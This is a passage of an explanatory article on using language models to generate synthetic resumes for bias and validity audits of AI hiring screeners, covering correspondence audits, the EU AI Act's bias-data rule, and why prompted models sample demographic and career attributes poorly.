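# Synthetic Resumes Written by Language Models, and the Validity of Tests Built on Them

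## What are synthetic resumes, and why have a language model write them?

A synthetic resume describes a made-up person and is written for research or testing. Researchers use synthetic resumes mainly to test systems that sort job applicants. In the simplest test, a researcher copies a resume, puts the name Emily Walsh on the original and Lakisha Washington on the copy, gives both to the system and compares the scores. The resumes are otherwise identical, so if the scores keep differing in the same direction over many such pairs, the names are the cause.

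The screener is the system being tested, which scores, ranks or selects resumes. Researchers used to write test resumes by hand or assemble them from lists of schools and employers. Many now use a language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, as the generator that writes them. Screeners are often language models too, so a study that names GPT-4o may have used it as the generator, the screener, or both. Readers need to know which before they can judge how much the result reflects the screener and how much it reflects how the generator writes.

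Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the name test on fourteen language models, using them only as screeners. The researchers built the candidate profiles by a fixed procedure from databases of schools and employers. For each of about 6,000 real job postings, they made four pairs of profiles, identical except for a distinctively Black or distinctively White name, and asked the model to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, only the White name got a "yes" in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black name in 443, a gap of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points, in favour of White names. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap in favour of Black names, the largest being 3.01 points for Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no gap on race or gender. Only one model in the panel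 dates from 2023, so there is little evidence for the older pattern, but a finding about GPT-3.5 clearly cannot be assumed to hold for current screeners.

### The correspondence audit

Gao and colleagues took their design from labour economics, where it is called a correspondence audit. Researchers submit matched applications that differ in one signal, such as the name, and compare the outcomes. The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), in which human employers in Boston and Chicago screened the applications. It cites British studies of the same kind going back to 1970.

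Survey data could not show whether employers discriminate by race. Employers see more about applicants than researchers do, so a racial gap in hiring might reflect something the survey left out. Earlier researchers had sent matched pairs of trained actors to interviews, but two people are never quite alike, and the actors knew what the study was about. Sending employers fictitious resumes instead avoids both problems with actors.

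Bertrand and Mullainathan began with real resumes from two job-search websites, all more than six months old, and removed names and contact details. They moved the Boston resumes to Chicago and the Chicago resumes to Boston, replacing schools and employers with local ones, so that no actual job seeker would appear in the experiment. They sorted the resumes into a higher-quality and a lower-quality pool. From Massachusetts birth certificates for 1974 to 1979, they picked first names far more common in one racial group than in the other. They asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested, and dropped names that respondents did not associate with the expected race. Most job advertisements received four resumes, two from each pool, and the researchers randomly gave one of the two from each pool an African-American name.

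Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 resumes in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with White names and 6.45 percent of those with African-American names. Eight extra years of experience on a resume raised the callback rate by about as much as this gap of 3.2 percentage points. Gao and colleagues report that a much larger replication by Kline, Rose and Walters in 2022, with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms, still found a gap of 1.6 points.

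### Why real resumes are hard to use

Even in 2001 the researchers could not simply send out the resumes they had found, because those belonged to people looking for work. Privacy is still an obstacle, and resumes also seldom state the traits that a bias test is about. *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo, 2025) lists nine published sets of resumes and biographies, three of them public. One had 24,000 resumes and no demographic data, another had 400,000 short biographies with gender only, and the third had 230,000 resumes with some mentions of age, gender and religion, all from the IT sector of a Ukrainian job site. Saldivar and colleagues asked people to donate their CVs instead.

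Real resumes also do not come in matched pairs. Gao and colleagues make this criticism of a 2023 audit of language models that used resumes scraped from the web and found no bias by race or gender. The candidates differed in education, experience and skills, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of race.

It is also hard to test how good a screener is, because nobody knows which of two real applicants was better. Researchers have compared screeners with human ratings or with lists of people whom employers hired, but Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) object in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that human decisions are biased and often wrong. A screener that agreed perfectly with the employers of 2001 would have copied their preference for applicants named Emily.

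Castleman and colleagues add the problem of contamination. Developers train language models on large amounts of public text, which may include a public set of resumes. If the resumes used in a test were in the screener's training data, its results could look better or worse than they would on new applicants. This concern comes from research on other tests of language models, where leaked questions have distorted scores.

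### What a language model adds

Writing matched resumes by hand was enough for a one-off study of four kinds of office and sales job, but it is too slow for testing hiring software. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of them at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, point out in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that firms retrain and redeploy their matching systems far faster than anyone can write new sets of resumes. A language model can cheaply write fluent, job-specific resumes from a list of requirements, then write new ones for the next version of the screener.

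A language model can also write resumes for nearly any occupation. For a study published in PNAS in November 2026, six models wrote 35,280 resumes across 98 occupations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). The resumes can be new each time. Castleman and colleagues collected 186 current job descriptions and had models write resumes to fit them. An auditor who repeats the procedure with next month's openings gets resumes that were not in any screener's training data.

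In a hand-made audit, the researcher swaps the name on a fixed resume and changes nothing else. A model writing the second version may also change a verb, drop an achievement or make the candidate sound more senior. Yashwant and colleagues call this the main new risk, because a change in apparent qualification gets mixed up with the demographic signal (the part of the resume that suggests gender, ethnicity, age or a similar trait), and either could cause a gap in scores.

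### The rule in the EU AI Act

European law gives companies another reason to try synthetic data first. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk. A provider checking whether its screener treats ethnic groups differently may need to know applicants' ethnicity. Like religion and health, ethnicity is one of the "special categories" of personal data that EU law protects most strictly. Article 4a of the Act lets providers process such data to detect and correct bias only in exceptional cases and under six conditions. The first is that bias detection and correction "cannot be effectively fulfilled by processing other data ...". The provider must also record why other data would not work.

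The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added Article 4a and deleted Article 10(5), which previously contained the rule for high-risk systems. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026. It extends the same permission, under the same safeguards, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. The permission already applies, but the Act's main duties for high-risk recruitment systems start on 2 December 2027.

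Papers from before the change cite the old article number. Saldivar and colleagues read the old Article 10(5) as explicitly recommending synthetic data. The current wording is narrower and sets a condition on the use of sensitive data. It does not require anyone to generate resumes, nor does it make a test on generated resumes sufficient. The word "effectively" is important because a provider has grounds for saying that it needs the real data if synthetic resumes give a distorted picture of a screener.

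### What makes such a test valid

A test has internal validity if it isolates the effect it is meant to measure, and external validity if that effect also holds for real applicants.

Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names to resumes at random, so resumes with White names were on average no better than the others. This gave their experiment internal validity, which tests on language models can lose for reasons unrelated to the resumes themselves. *Beyond the Name* (2026) describes an audit of nine openly available models that made 41,717 pairwise comparisons of resumes. When the format forced the model to pick one of the two, the selection-rate ratio was 0.39, meaning that one group was selected at 39 percent of the other's rate. The forced choice and the order of the resumes produced this ratio, which would otherwise suggest severe discrimination, since American employment guidelines treat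 a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, guarded against one such error by showing each pair of CVs to 22 models twice, with the male and female names swapped the second time, so that a preference for one CV could not be mistaken for a preference for one gender.

Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged limits to their study's external validity. They measured callbacks, not job offers or wages. They varied names rather than race, and many African-Americans do not have a distinctive name. They covered only newspaper advertisements, though many people find work through acquaintances.

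Their figures also show why the choice of resumes matters. Among lower-quality resumes, callbacks were 8.50 percent for White names and 6.19 percent for African-American names, a gap of 2.3 points. Among higher-quality resumes, they were 10.79 and 6.70 percent, a gap of 4.1 points. These estimates come from about 1,200 resumes per group and carry some error, but a researcher who had sent only strong resumes would have reported nearly twice the gap of one who had sent only weak ones, and both experiments would have been internally sound. An attribute is a fact a resume conveys, such as a degree, years of experience or a career gap. The target distribution is the mix of attributes, and of their combinations, that a researcher wants the test data to have. A generator that tends to write strong candidates skews the data toward them, and the researcher may not notice.

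The two aims conflict somewhat. *PopResume* (2026) points out that adding demographic signals to resumes by hand breaks the links in the population between a person's group and the rest of their record. If women in a given labour market have more career gaps than men, a matched pair of resumes with identical careers omits this difference. The audit has to break these links to isolate the effect of the signal, but it then cannot show how the screener treats men and women with the records they actually have.

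### Three uses of generated resumes

Synthetic resumes are most often used to measure demographic bias. The researcher starts with a base resume and makes variants, which are copies changed in one controlled respect. Yashwant and colleagues had language models write 100 base candidates for five job openings, and then nine variants of each, with signals of gender, age, place of residence, language or disability. Their screener was a smaller model that turns texts into lists of numbers and ranks candidates by similarity to the job description. Changes in score and in who made the shortlist stayed within tolerance for every variant. Two measures of the ranking gave borderline results, one of them on the neutral version with no signal, which suggests that some of the movement was noise. Details other than names can also serve as signals. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big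 Impact*, turned 100 neutral resumes into 4,000 variants for Singapore using languages, hobbies, volunteering and similar details. The language models that screened them favoured resumes with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men.

Other researchers want to test whether a screener picks the better candidate, so they have to create resumes for which the better candidate is known in advance. Castleman and colleagues split each job description into required and preferred qualifications and had a model write a base resume that meets exactly the required ones. They removed one to three of these at random to create a weaker candidate, and added one to three preferred ones to create a stronger one. One candidate counts as better only if they have all of the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the resumes, and nine models, including those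 two, screened them.

When two candidates differed by one qualification, GPT-5, a 2025 model, chose the better one in 83 to 90 percent of pairs, and the older GPT-4o-mini did so in 50 to 59 percent. When they differed by three, GPT-5 chose the better one in 98 to 99 percent. For most of the models, most errors were refusals to choose. However, the definition of "better" covers only clear cases. It doesn't determine who is better when one applicant has the degree and the other has more years of experience, and many real shortlists include such choices.

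The remaining use is to study the generator itself. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) describes the PNAS study as following gender bias from the writing of the resume to the shortlist, since applicants now use language models to write resumes and employers use them to select candidates. The researchers randomly assigned a gender in the prompt and examined what the models wrote, then separately examined how models scored it. A tendency to describe women's work in different words is a result in this study but an error in a name test, because the screener could react to the wording as well as the name.

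## How does prompting a model differ from sampling a statistical distribution?

A researcher who wants 1,000 synthetic resumes can write a program that draws each attribute at random from stated probabilities, or ask a language model for a resume 1,000 times. The resumes will vary either way, but only the program lets the researcher decide in advance how common each kind of candidate will be.

To write a program that samples resumes, the researcher lists the attributes and gives each value a probability, for example 0.5 for a woman, 0.3 for a master's degree and 0.2 for a career gap. These are marginal distributions, or how often each value occurs on its own. The researcher also has to choose the joint distribution, which is how often values occur together. If the program draws the three attributes independently, a woman with a master's degree and a career gap has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3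 × 0.2 = 0.03, or about 30 resumes in 1,000. If gaps should be more common among women, the program can draw gender first and then set the probability of a gap to 0.3 for women and 0.1 for men. The overall share of gaps is still 0.2, but the probability of the combination rises to 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045, or about 45 resumes in 1,000. A template then turns the values into a document. All of these choices are in the code, where other researchers can read and dispute them.

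A language model has no such list. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes p(token | prompt, earlier tokens), the probability of every possible next token given the prompt and the text so far. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole resume is the product of all the steps:

p(resume | prompt) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

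The share of resumes with a master's degree is the sum of the probabilities of every possible text that mentions one, whether as "MSc", "M.S." or "Master of Science". There are too many such texts to add up, so the researcher has to generate a batch of resumes and count. The share also changes with the wording of the prompt and with whatever comes earlier in the resume. For example, if the text gives a graduation year of 1994, the later jobs have to fit it. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that developers built these models to draw tokens, and that a token rarely corresponds to one meaningful choice. Nobody set the shares of degrees, ages and career gaps, which are by-products of drawing tokens.

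### What temperature changes

Most models have a temperature setting, T, that makes their output more or less random. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose at some point in a resume the model gives "Bachelor" a probability of 0.70 and "Master" 0.30. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares both numbers, giving 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 0.84 and 0.16. At a temperature of 2, it takes square roots and rescales them, giving about 0.60 and 0.40.

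Neither setting lets the researcher directly specify a target share. To get 55 percent "Bachelor" in this example, the researcher would need a temperature of about 4.2. An even split would need an infinite temperature, and no temperature can make "Master" more common than "Bachelor", because temperature never changes which option is more likely. The same temperature applies to every other token in the resume, including those that spell an employer's name or close a date range, so a temperature high enough to balance the degrees would ruin the text.

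Researchers have seen this damage at much lower settings. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced unreadable output for three of fifteen distributions when asked for long lists of random numbers at a temperature of 1.2. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 10 on other models. The samples still failed statistical tests against the requested distribution, and more of the answers became unusable as the temperature rose.

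### Why separate calls miss a quota

A researcher who needs exactly 500 women among 1,000 candidates can have a program shuffle a list of 500 women and 500 men. Calling a model 1,000 times doesn't guarantee that split, because each call starts from the same prompt and has no record of the others. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the answers to two identical prompts as independent simulations of the same random process. Even if every call had a probability of exactly 0.5 of producing a woman, the total would typically differ from 500 by about 16, and it would equal 500 only about one time in forty.

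Separate calls to a model vary by chance, but independent draws in a statistical program vary by the same amount, so this variation matters little. An error in the model's probability matters much more. If the probability of a woman's resume is really 0.75, the researcher should expect 750 women in 1,000 resumes, and extra calls only bring the share closer to 75 percent. Zhao and colleagues write the expected error of separate calls as a fixed mismatch plus noise that shrinks with the square root of the number of calls, so a larger sample reduces only the noise.

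An instruction such as "half of the candidates should be women" describes the whole set of resumes, but each call to the model writes only one. Adding it to the prompt can therefore produce the target share only if the model writes a woman's resume with a probability of one half on each call.

### How well models sample on request

In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested whether prompted models can sample from a requested distribution, mostly with tasks much simpler than writing a resume. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) told models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, one answer per call. When the requested share of "1" was 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 calls. Seven other models behaved much the same way, answering "0" almost every time when the requested share was just under half and "1" almost every time when it was just over. If a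 resume generator behaved like this, telling it to give 40 percent of candidates a career gap would produce almost no candidates with one.

Raising the temperature to 2, the highest setting available, made almost no difference. Gu and colleagues suggest this is likely because many models write out some reasoning before they answer. That reasoning may already determine the answer, so flattening the probabilities of the final token has little effect.

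Zhao and colleagues ran a larger experiment on eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They requested samples from fifteen standard distributions, making 1,000 separate calls for each. Ten of the models failed the statistical test for all fifteen distributions, and the eleventh, Llama 4 Scout, passed it for one.

The next experiment most resembles resume writing. Six models each wrote 1,000 short descriptions of a person wearing a coat, again in separate calls. The prompt gave target shares for men and women and for each ethnic group, taken from US Census Bureau figures, and a target distribution of heights. Every model missed every target. The table gives the results for three of the models.

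| | Target | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men (%) | 49.5 | 75.0 | 60.4 | 2.8 |
| White (%) | 57.5 | 41.8 | 54.5 | 51.3 |
| Hispanic (%) | 20.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 42.9 |
| Black (%) | 12.6 | 24.7 | 10.7 | 1.1 |
| Asian (%) | 6.5 | 33.5 | 28.5 | 4.7 |
| Standard deviation of height (cm) | 10.0 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 1.5 |

The errors run in opposite directions, so a correction for one model would make another worse. Heights bunched around the average in every case, which suggests that a generator might also write too few candidates with very short or very long careers. When Zhao and colleagues gave five models one attribute at a time, 19 of 20 tests still failed, so the difficulty was not just that the prompt had set four targets at once.

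Newer models are not reliably better than GPT-4o at sampling from a distribution. Gu and colleagues asked recent Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each picked one of the servers only about 0.1 percent of the time. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) had models draw 100 samples for each of 448 problems. GPT-4o's samples were statistically acceptable for 23.9 percent of the problems, compared with 15.2 percent for the newer GPT-5.4 and 4.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, reached 32.6 percent. The threshold was lenient, since the researchers rejected a model's samples only when true random draws would almost never look like them.

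Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 97.8 percent of the time when given only two samples per problem. Reading two or three generated resumes and finding them plausible is about the same check, and it tells the reader almost nothing about the mix in a set of 1,000. Abaskohi and colleagues found that temperature matters for some models. Nemotron's score on part of the benchmark rose from about 5 percent at a temperature of 0.1 to about 40 percent at 1.2. A very low temperature is therefore a bad choice for a generator, but even the best setting left most problems unsolved. Letting models reason at length before answering added at most 3.5 points.

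*Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reported more favourable results. Larger models sampled from simple stated distributions surprisingly well, sometimes matching the target more closely than a true random sampler would. They may have done this by balancing later answers against earlier ones, which is possible only when the answers are in the same response. Yang and Zhang saw this when they asked for ten answers at a time. The average moved towards the requested share, but the number of "1"s varied too little between batches. When asked for 15 percent "1"s, most models gave exactly one in nearly every batch, whereas random draws would give three or more in about 18 percent of batches.

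A researcher who needs a quota may welcome too little variation. But generating a whole sample in one response is hard to do for resumes, because 1,000 full resumes, unlike 1,000 numbers, do not fit. Zhao and colleagues found that even when models wrote 1,000 numbers in one response, the median model passed the test for 7 percent of the distributions and GPT-4o, the best, for 40 percent. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* reports worse results for conditional distributions, which a resume set needs whenever the chance of one attribute, such as a career gap, should vary with another.

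*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the pattern as a gap between describing a probability distribution and sampling from it. A model can correctly report that a biased coin lands heads 70 percent of the time and still fail to generate heads at that rate. The paper also cites a result that bears directly on resumes. When asked for a random name, the small model Mistral-7B-Instruct chose "Avery" 40 times as often as US population figures would predict.

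Models sample much more accurately when the randomness comes from outside the model. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked the model to convert it into a draw from the requested distribution. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters or more did this well enough to pass the tests, because the task is then ordinary arithmetic. Letting the model write and run code also works, but in their tests the code environment seemed to start from the same random seed every time, so the results repeated until the prompt told the model to set a new seed. A seed the model invents itself is not random enough to replace an outside one. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B, told to produce random strings, kept starting them with the same characters, "K7mP9xQ2". For the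 same reason, some researchers use a program to draw a candidate's attributes and have the model write only the wording.

### Why the output varies so little

Training is part of the cause. A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers then tune it on example answers and on judgements of which answers are better. This stage is called post-training, or alignment training when the aim is to fit human preferences. Gu and colleagues measured the probabilities two models assigned to the digits 0 to 9 when asked for a random one. The base version of Qwen3-8B gave each digit between 5 and 14 percent, while the tuned version put 66 percent on a single digit. OLMo 3, an openly documented model, showed the same change. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites a related measurement by Yang and Holtzman, in which alignment cut the number of plausible next steps from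 about 12 to about 1.2.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed OLMo 3 through each stage of its training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Averaged over 15 tasks, the two finished versions kept 38 and 34 percent of the base model's diversity. In the version trained to reason step by step, nearly all of the loss came when developers tuned it on examples written by two other models. Turning off the written reasoning did not restore the diversity.

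The wording, however, stayed varied. On creative-writing prompts, a measure of vocabulary diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the reasoning version, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues did not test resumes, but the same could easily happen with them. Fifty resumes can describe the same career with different verbs and employers, and a researcher who checks only for duplicate sentences would miss the repetition.

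A formula for preference training shows how this narrowing comes about. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give the standard result for the model that this training aims at:

new probability of a text ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The reward measures how much raters like the text, and β sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to its old behaviour. If two resumes were equally likely before training and raters prefer the first by a reward of 2β, the first becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the second, and a 50–50 split becomes about 88–12. A modest shared preference can therefore make the alternative rare. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves a version of this for groups that disagree, showing that the model produces the majority's favourite at a rate far above the majority's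 share of the population.

Raters also tend to prefer conventional text. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that people favour answers to which a base model assigns high probability, even among equally correct ones. If the reward grows with the logarithm of the old probability, the formula raises that probability to a power greater than 1, as a low temperature does. With a power of 2, two options with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 move to 0.84 and 0.16 after rescaling. Raising the temperature can reverse this for a single word, but the outline of a career is spread over hundreds of tokens. In line with this, *Diverse Preference Learning* finds that raising the temperature restores small-scale variety but quickly lowers quality.

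Going back to a base model also has drawbacks. In a creative-writing test by Karouzos and colleagues, a model used as a judge chose the finished models' stories over the base model's in more than 97 percent of comparisons. In other tasks, some of the variety that the finished models had lost was wrong answers.

Training can reduce this loss of variety. Skobelev and colleagues measured variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt match, and divided the model's chance by the real population's. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little. On survey questions, three of four small models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and training on enough real responses brought all four close to 1. On programming tasks, some models' answers varied too much at first, and training corrected that as well. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language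 Models* (2026), training 12 models directly on sampling exercises improved their accuracy on distributions they had not been trained on.

Neither method is yet much help to someone who needs test resumes. The first requires a large sample from the target distribution, but researchers lack real resumes with demographic data. A ratio of 1 also does not guarantee that two distributions match, because two candidates are as likely to share a gender in a set with 70 percent men as in one with 70 percent women.

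### Resumes drawn from stated probabilities

Many of the largest audits avoid these problems by using language models only as screeners. An, Huang, Lin and Tai describe one such audit in *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025). They built about 361,000 fictitious resumes with randomly assigned work experience, education and skills, and added names that signal gender and race. Five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, scored the resumes from 0 to 100. Unlike a matched-pair test, this design compares candidates with different careers and relies on random assignment to make the groups equally qualified on average.

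Compared with White men with the same qualifications, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. Even such small gaps on a 100-point scale can change who advances, because many candidates score close to any cut-off. An and colleagues estimate that, with a pass mark of 80, the gaps would raise Black women's chance of advancing by 1.7 percentage points and lower Black men's by 1.4. All five models favoured women, and most scored Black men below White men.

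The June 2026 audit of fourteen models by Gao and colleagues also relies on fixed construction. They chose entry-level job postings to match the mix of firms in the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, and followed that study's rules for filling in degrees, grades, past employers and time in each job. They chose schools and employers to suit the posting's location and industry, and drew names from published lists with equal probability. The screeners received each profile as labelled fields in JSON, so there was no prose to differ between candidates.

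Only pairs in which the two candidates got different answers carry information about bias, and the researchers tested whether these split evenly. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the split favoured White names, with a test statistic of about 186, far above the significance threshold of 3.84. The gender results, from 48,048 pairs per model, changed over time much as the race results did. GPT-3.5 Turbo said "yes" to men 1.92 percentage points more often than to women. Of twelve later models, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap.

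In two careful audits of GPT-3.5 Turbo, An and colleagues found that it favoured women, while Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men. No language model wrote the resumes in either study, so a generator's style cannot explain the conflict. In one study the model gave a score out of 100, and in the other it made a one-word decision about a real job posting. The resumes also differed, and the version of the model may have too.

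### Assumptions made for convenience

A sampler uses whatever probabilities it is given, so it also reproduces its author's shortcuts. For *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) drew 14,000 CVs for each of six occupations in Mexico. The text came from fixed lists, and GPT-4o was used only for scoring. The August 2024 version scored 2,350 CVs per occupation, each once as a man's and once as a woman's. It tended to give truck drivers higher scores when they were presented as men, and nurses, primary school teachers and chief financial officers higher scores when they were presented as women.

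Every candidate had five to seven years of experience, with each length equally likely, and two earlier jobs at firms from a list of Mexico's 500 largest. Candidates for chief financial officer had degrees from one of seven private universities. The program drew all of this independently of gender. These choices allow a clean comparison of men and women, and Cruz and colleagues confirmed that the two groups were balanced. But the choices also leave out most of the labour market. Few chief financial officers have only five years of experience, and many cleaners and drivers have never worked for a large company, or have worked informally.

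The researchers took the same shortcut with age. They changed the reported age and left the rest of the CV alone, so an older applicant had no more experience than a younger one. A lower score for the older applicant could reflect either age bias or the unexplained missing years. Drawing experience conditionally on age would fill those years, but the test could then no longer separate the effect of age from the effect of experience.

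### Building a sampler from donated CVs

Saldivar and colleagues generate synthetic CVs without using a language model to write the text. They estimated the generator's probabilities from real CVs to try to make them realistic. Between June 2023 and May 2024 they collected 1,211 donated CVs, mostly from Spain, and asked the donors about their age, gender, religion, disability and similar traits. After removing duplicates, incomplete files and files in formats their software could not read, they had 948. They removed personal details, translated the CVs into English where necessary and converted each into lists of education, jobs and skills. They then split the information into three unlinked tables so that the generator never worked from a complete donated CV.

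The user specifies a job sector, a number of years of experience and at least one demographic attribute, and the program calculates how long each section should be. To set the number of skills for a woman in law with five years of experience, it counts the skills in each CV from a woman, fits a Weibull distribution to these counts and draws a number from it. Saldivar and colleagues chose this distribution because it never produces negative values and needs only two parameters, shape and scale. The program does the same for people in law and for people with five years of experience, then combines the three draws, for example by averaging them, so draws of 6, 9 and 12 would give 9 skills. The mean of three draws varies less than a single draw, so averaging makes very short and very long sections rarer than in the donated CVs.

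To fill the sections, the program retrieves the CVs that fit all the requested characteristics and replaces their schools and employers with those of similar donors. It clusters the items by meaning. It picks a bachelor's degree at random and may add up to two master's degrees, a doctorate and a period abroad from the same cluster, as long as the dates follow a possible order. It chains jobs together in the same way until they add up to the requested years of experience. For skills, it ranks those the candidate is likely to have, given the degrees and jobs, and takes the top of the list instead of drawing at random. A skill that one lawyer in fifty has will almost never make the list, so this part of the sampler loses rare cases much as a language model does.

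Each item is plausible because a real person wrote it, and the text is less stilted than a template's. Crowdworkers asked to tell real CVs from synthetic ones were right only 53 percent of the time. But these CVs are lists of degrees, jobs and skills, with no names and no connected account of a career. They therefore contain little that would affect a screener sensitive to how applicants describe their achievements.

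To keep donors anonymous, the program generated synthetic CVs only when more than 20 donated CVs matched, and no combination of two demographic attributes reached that number. Each synthetic CV therefore represents only one attribute, such as being a woman or being over 50. This means the dataset cannot be used to look for a penalty like the one An and colleagues found for Black men, which appears only when race and gender vary together. The dataset also has no CVs representing disabled people or any religion except Christianity, and 87 percent of the candidates have either at most four years of experience or at least fifteen.

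Clusters and date rules still allowed some implausible careers, so a research assistant read all 2,218 generated CVs, rated their coherence from 1 to 5 and kept the 1,730 that scored at least 4. The instructions ruled out a web design graduate working as a motorcycle mechanic and a salesperson with a high-school diploma and expertise in schizophrenia therapies. They also ruled out a chief executive who later became an accounting assistant, although Saldivar and colleagues acknowledge that such careers are possible. People who change direction after redundancy, illness or migration have careers like that, and a screener may well treat them badly. The review also weakened the method's main advantage. Because the assistant removed 22 percent of the CVs by personal judgement, the probabilities in the code no longer matched the mix in the dataset, and the researchers had to count what was left,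 as they would have with a language model.

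## How do researchers build resumes with a language model?

Saldivar and colleagues needed CVs donated by more than a thousand people to build their sampler. A language model needs only a prompt, which can contain as little as a job title or as much as a finished resume. The more the researcher supplies, the less the model determines. The table lists four methods, from least input to most.

| The prompt contains | The researcher fixes | The generator decides |
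|---|---|---|
| An occupation | The job title | The whole career, the wording, and any hints of gender, age or ethnicity |
| A real resume as an example | The job title, the format, the length and the rough shape of the career | New employers, schools, skills and wording |
| Attributes drawn from data | The listed attributes and how often they occur together | The wording and every attribute not on the list |
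| A finished base resume | The whole document except one signal | How to word the change, and anything else it alters along the way |

### An occupation and nothing else

When researchers use a prompt such as "Write a resume for a nurse", the language model determines how long the nurse has worked, where the nurse trained and whether anything in the text hints at gender or age.

A bare prompt is acceptable when the researcher wants to study the generator. In the PNAS study of gender bias, for example, the models' choices were the result. But a bare prompt is a poor way to produce resumes for testing a screener. If nearly all the generated accountants have a master's degree, the researcher learns little about how the screener treats accountants without one.

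For some purposes, the mix of candidates hardly matters. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (2025) deals with software that extracts information from resumes and must handle many page layouts. The researchers collected resume templates, some with a single column and some with sidebars, and gave the text of each to a language model as context for new content. They deliberately varied the layout of the 2,994 resulting resumes but did not set the mix of careers.

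### A real resume as an example

Researchers can put a real resume in the prompt so that the model has a career to imitate. For *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Cohere's Command-R write 525 resumes from examples they had collected through social media.

The resumes in *JobResQA* (2026), a set of reading-comprehension questions about resumes and job descriptions, stay closer to the real ones they are based on. The researchers removed identifying details from real resumes and had GPT-4.1 (2025) rewrite them. The model replaced job titles and skills with related ones, rephrased the descriptions and shifted the dates without changing their order. The researchers also instructed it to keep the length similar and to sort the content into experience, education and skills.

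A resume rewritten this way keeps much of the structure of a real career, such as the number of jobs and the time between them. A model working from a job title has to make these details up. The rewritten resumes also keep any bias in whose resumes were collected. Seshadri and colleagues gathered resumes largely from people in technology and universities, because those were the people they knew.

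Someone may still recognise an unusual career if the model changes little of the original resume. Larger changes protect privacy better, but they also mean that more of the resume comes from the generator. *JobResQA* uses a temperature of 0.7, which favours the model's most likely replacements, so fifty different originals could end up with the same few job titles.

### Attributes first, text second

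Researchers can control the mix of candidates by having a program sample each candidate's attributes and asking the model only to write them up. For *EHR-Bench*, a Chinese-language test of recruitment tasks built partly at Alibaba, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each write half of one set of resumes. Each prompt gave an occupation, an amount of experience, a city, an industry and an education. Both models are also among the twelve that the benchmark tests. For sorting resumes by occupation, the researchers kept only 161 of 735 records, to bring the proportions closer to those in the company's recruitment data.

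A short list of attributes doesn't determine how often they should occur together. *PopResume* takes those frequencies from American surveys, by splitting the joint distribution for each job into four parts:

P(gender, race, age, state, education | job) × P(experience | all of these) × P(first name | gender, age) × P(surname | race)

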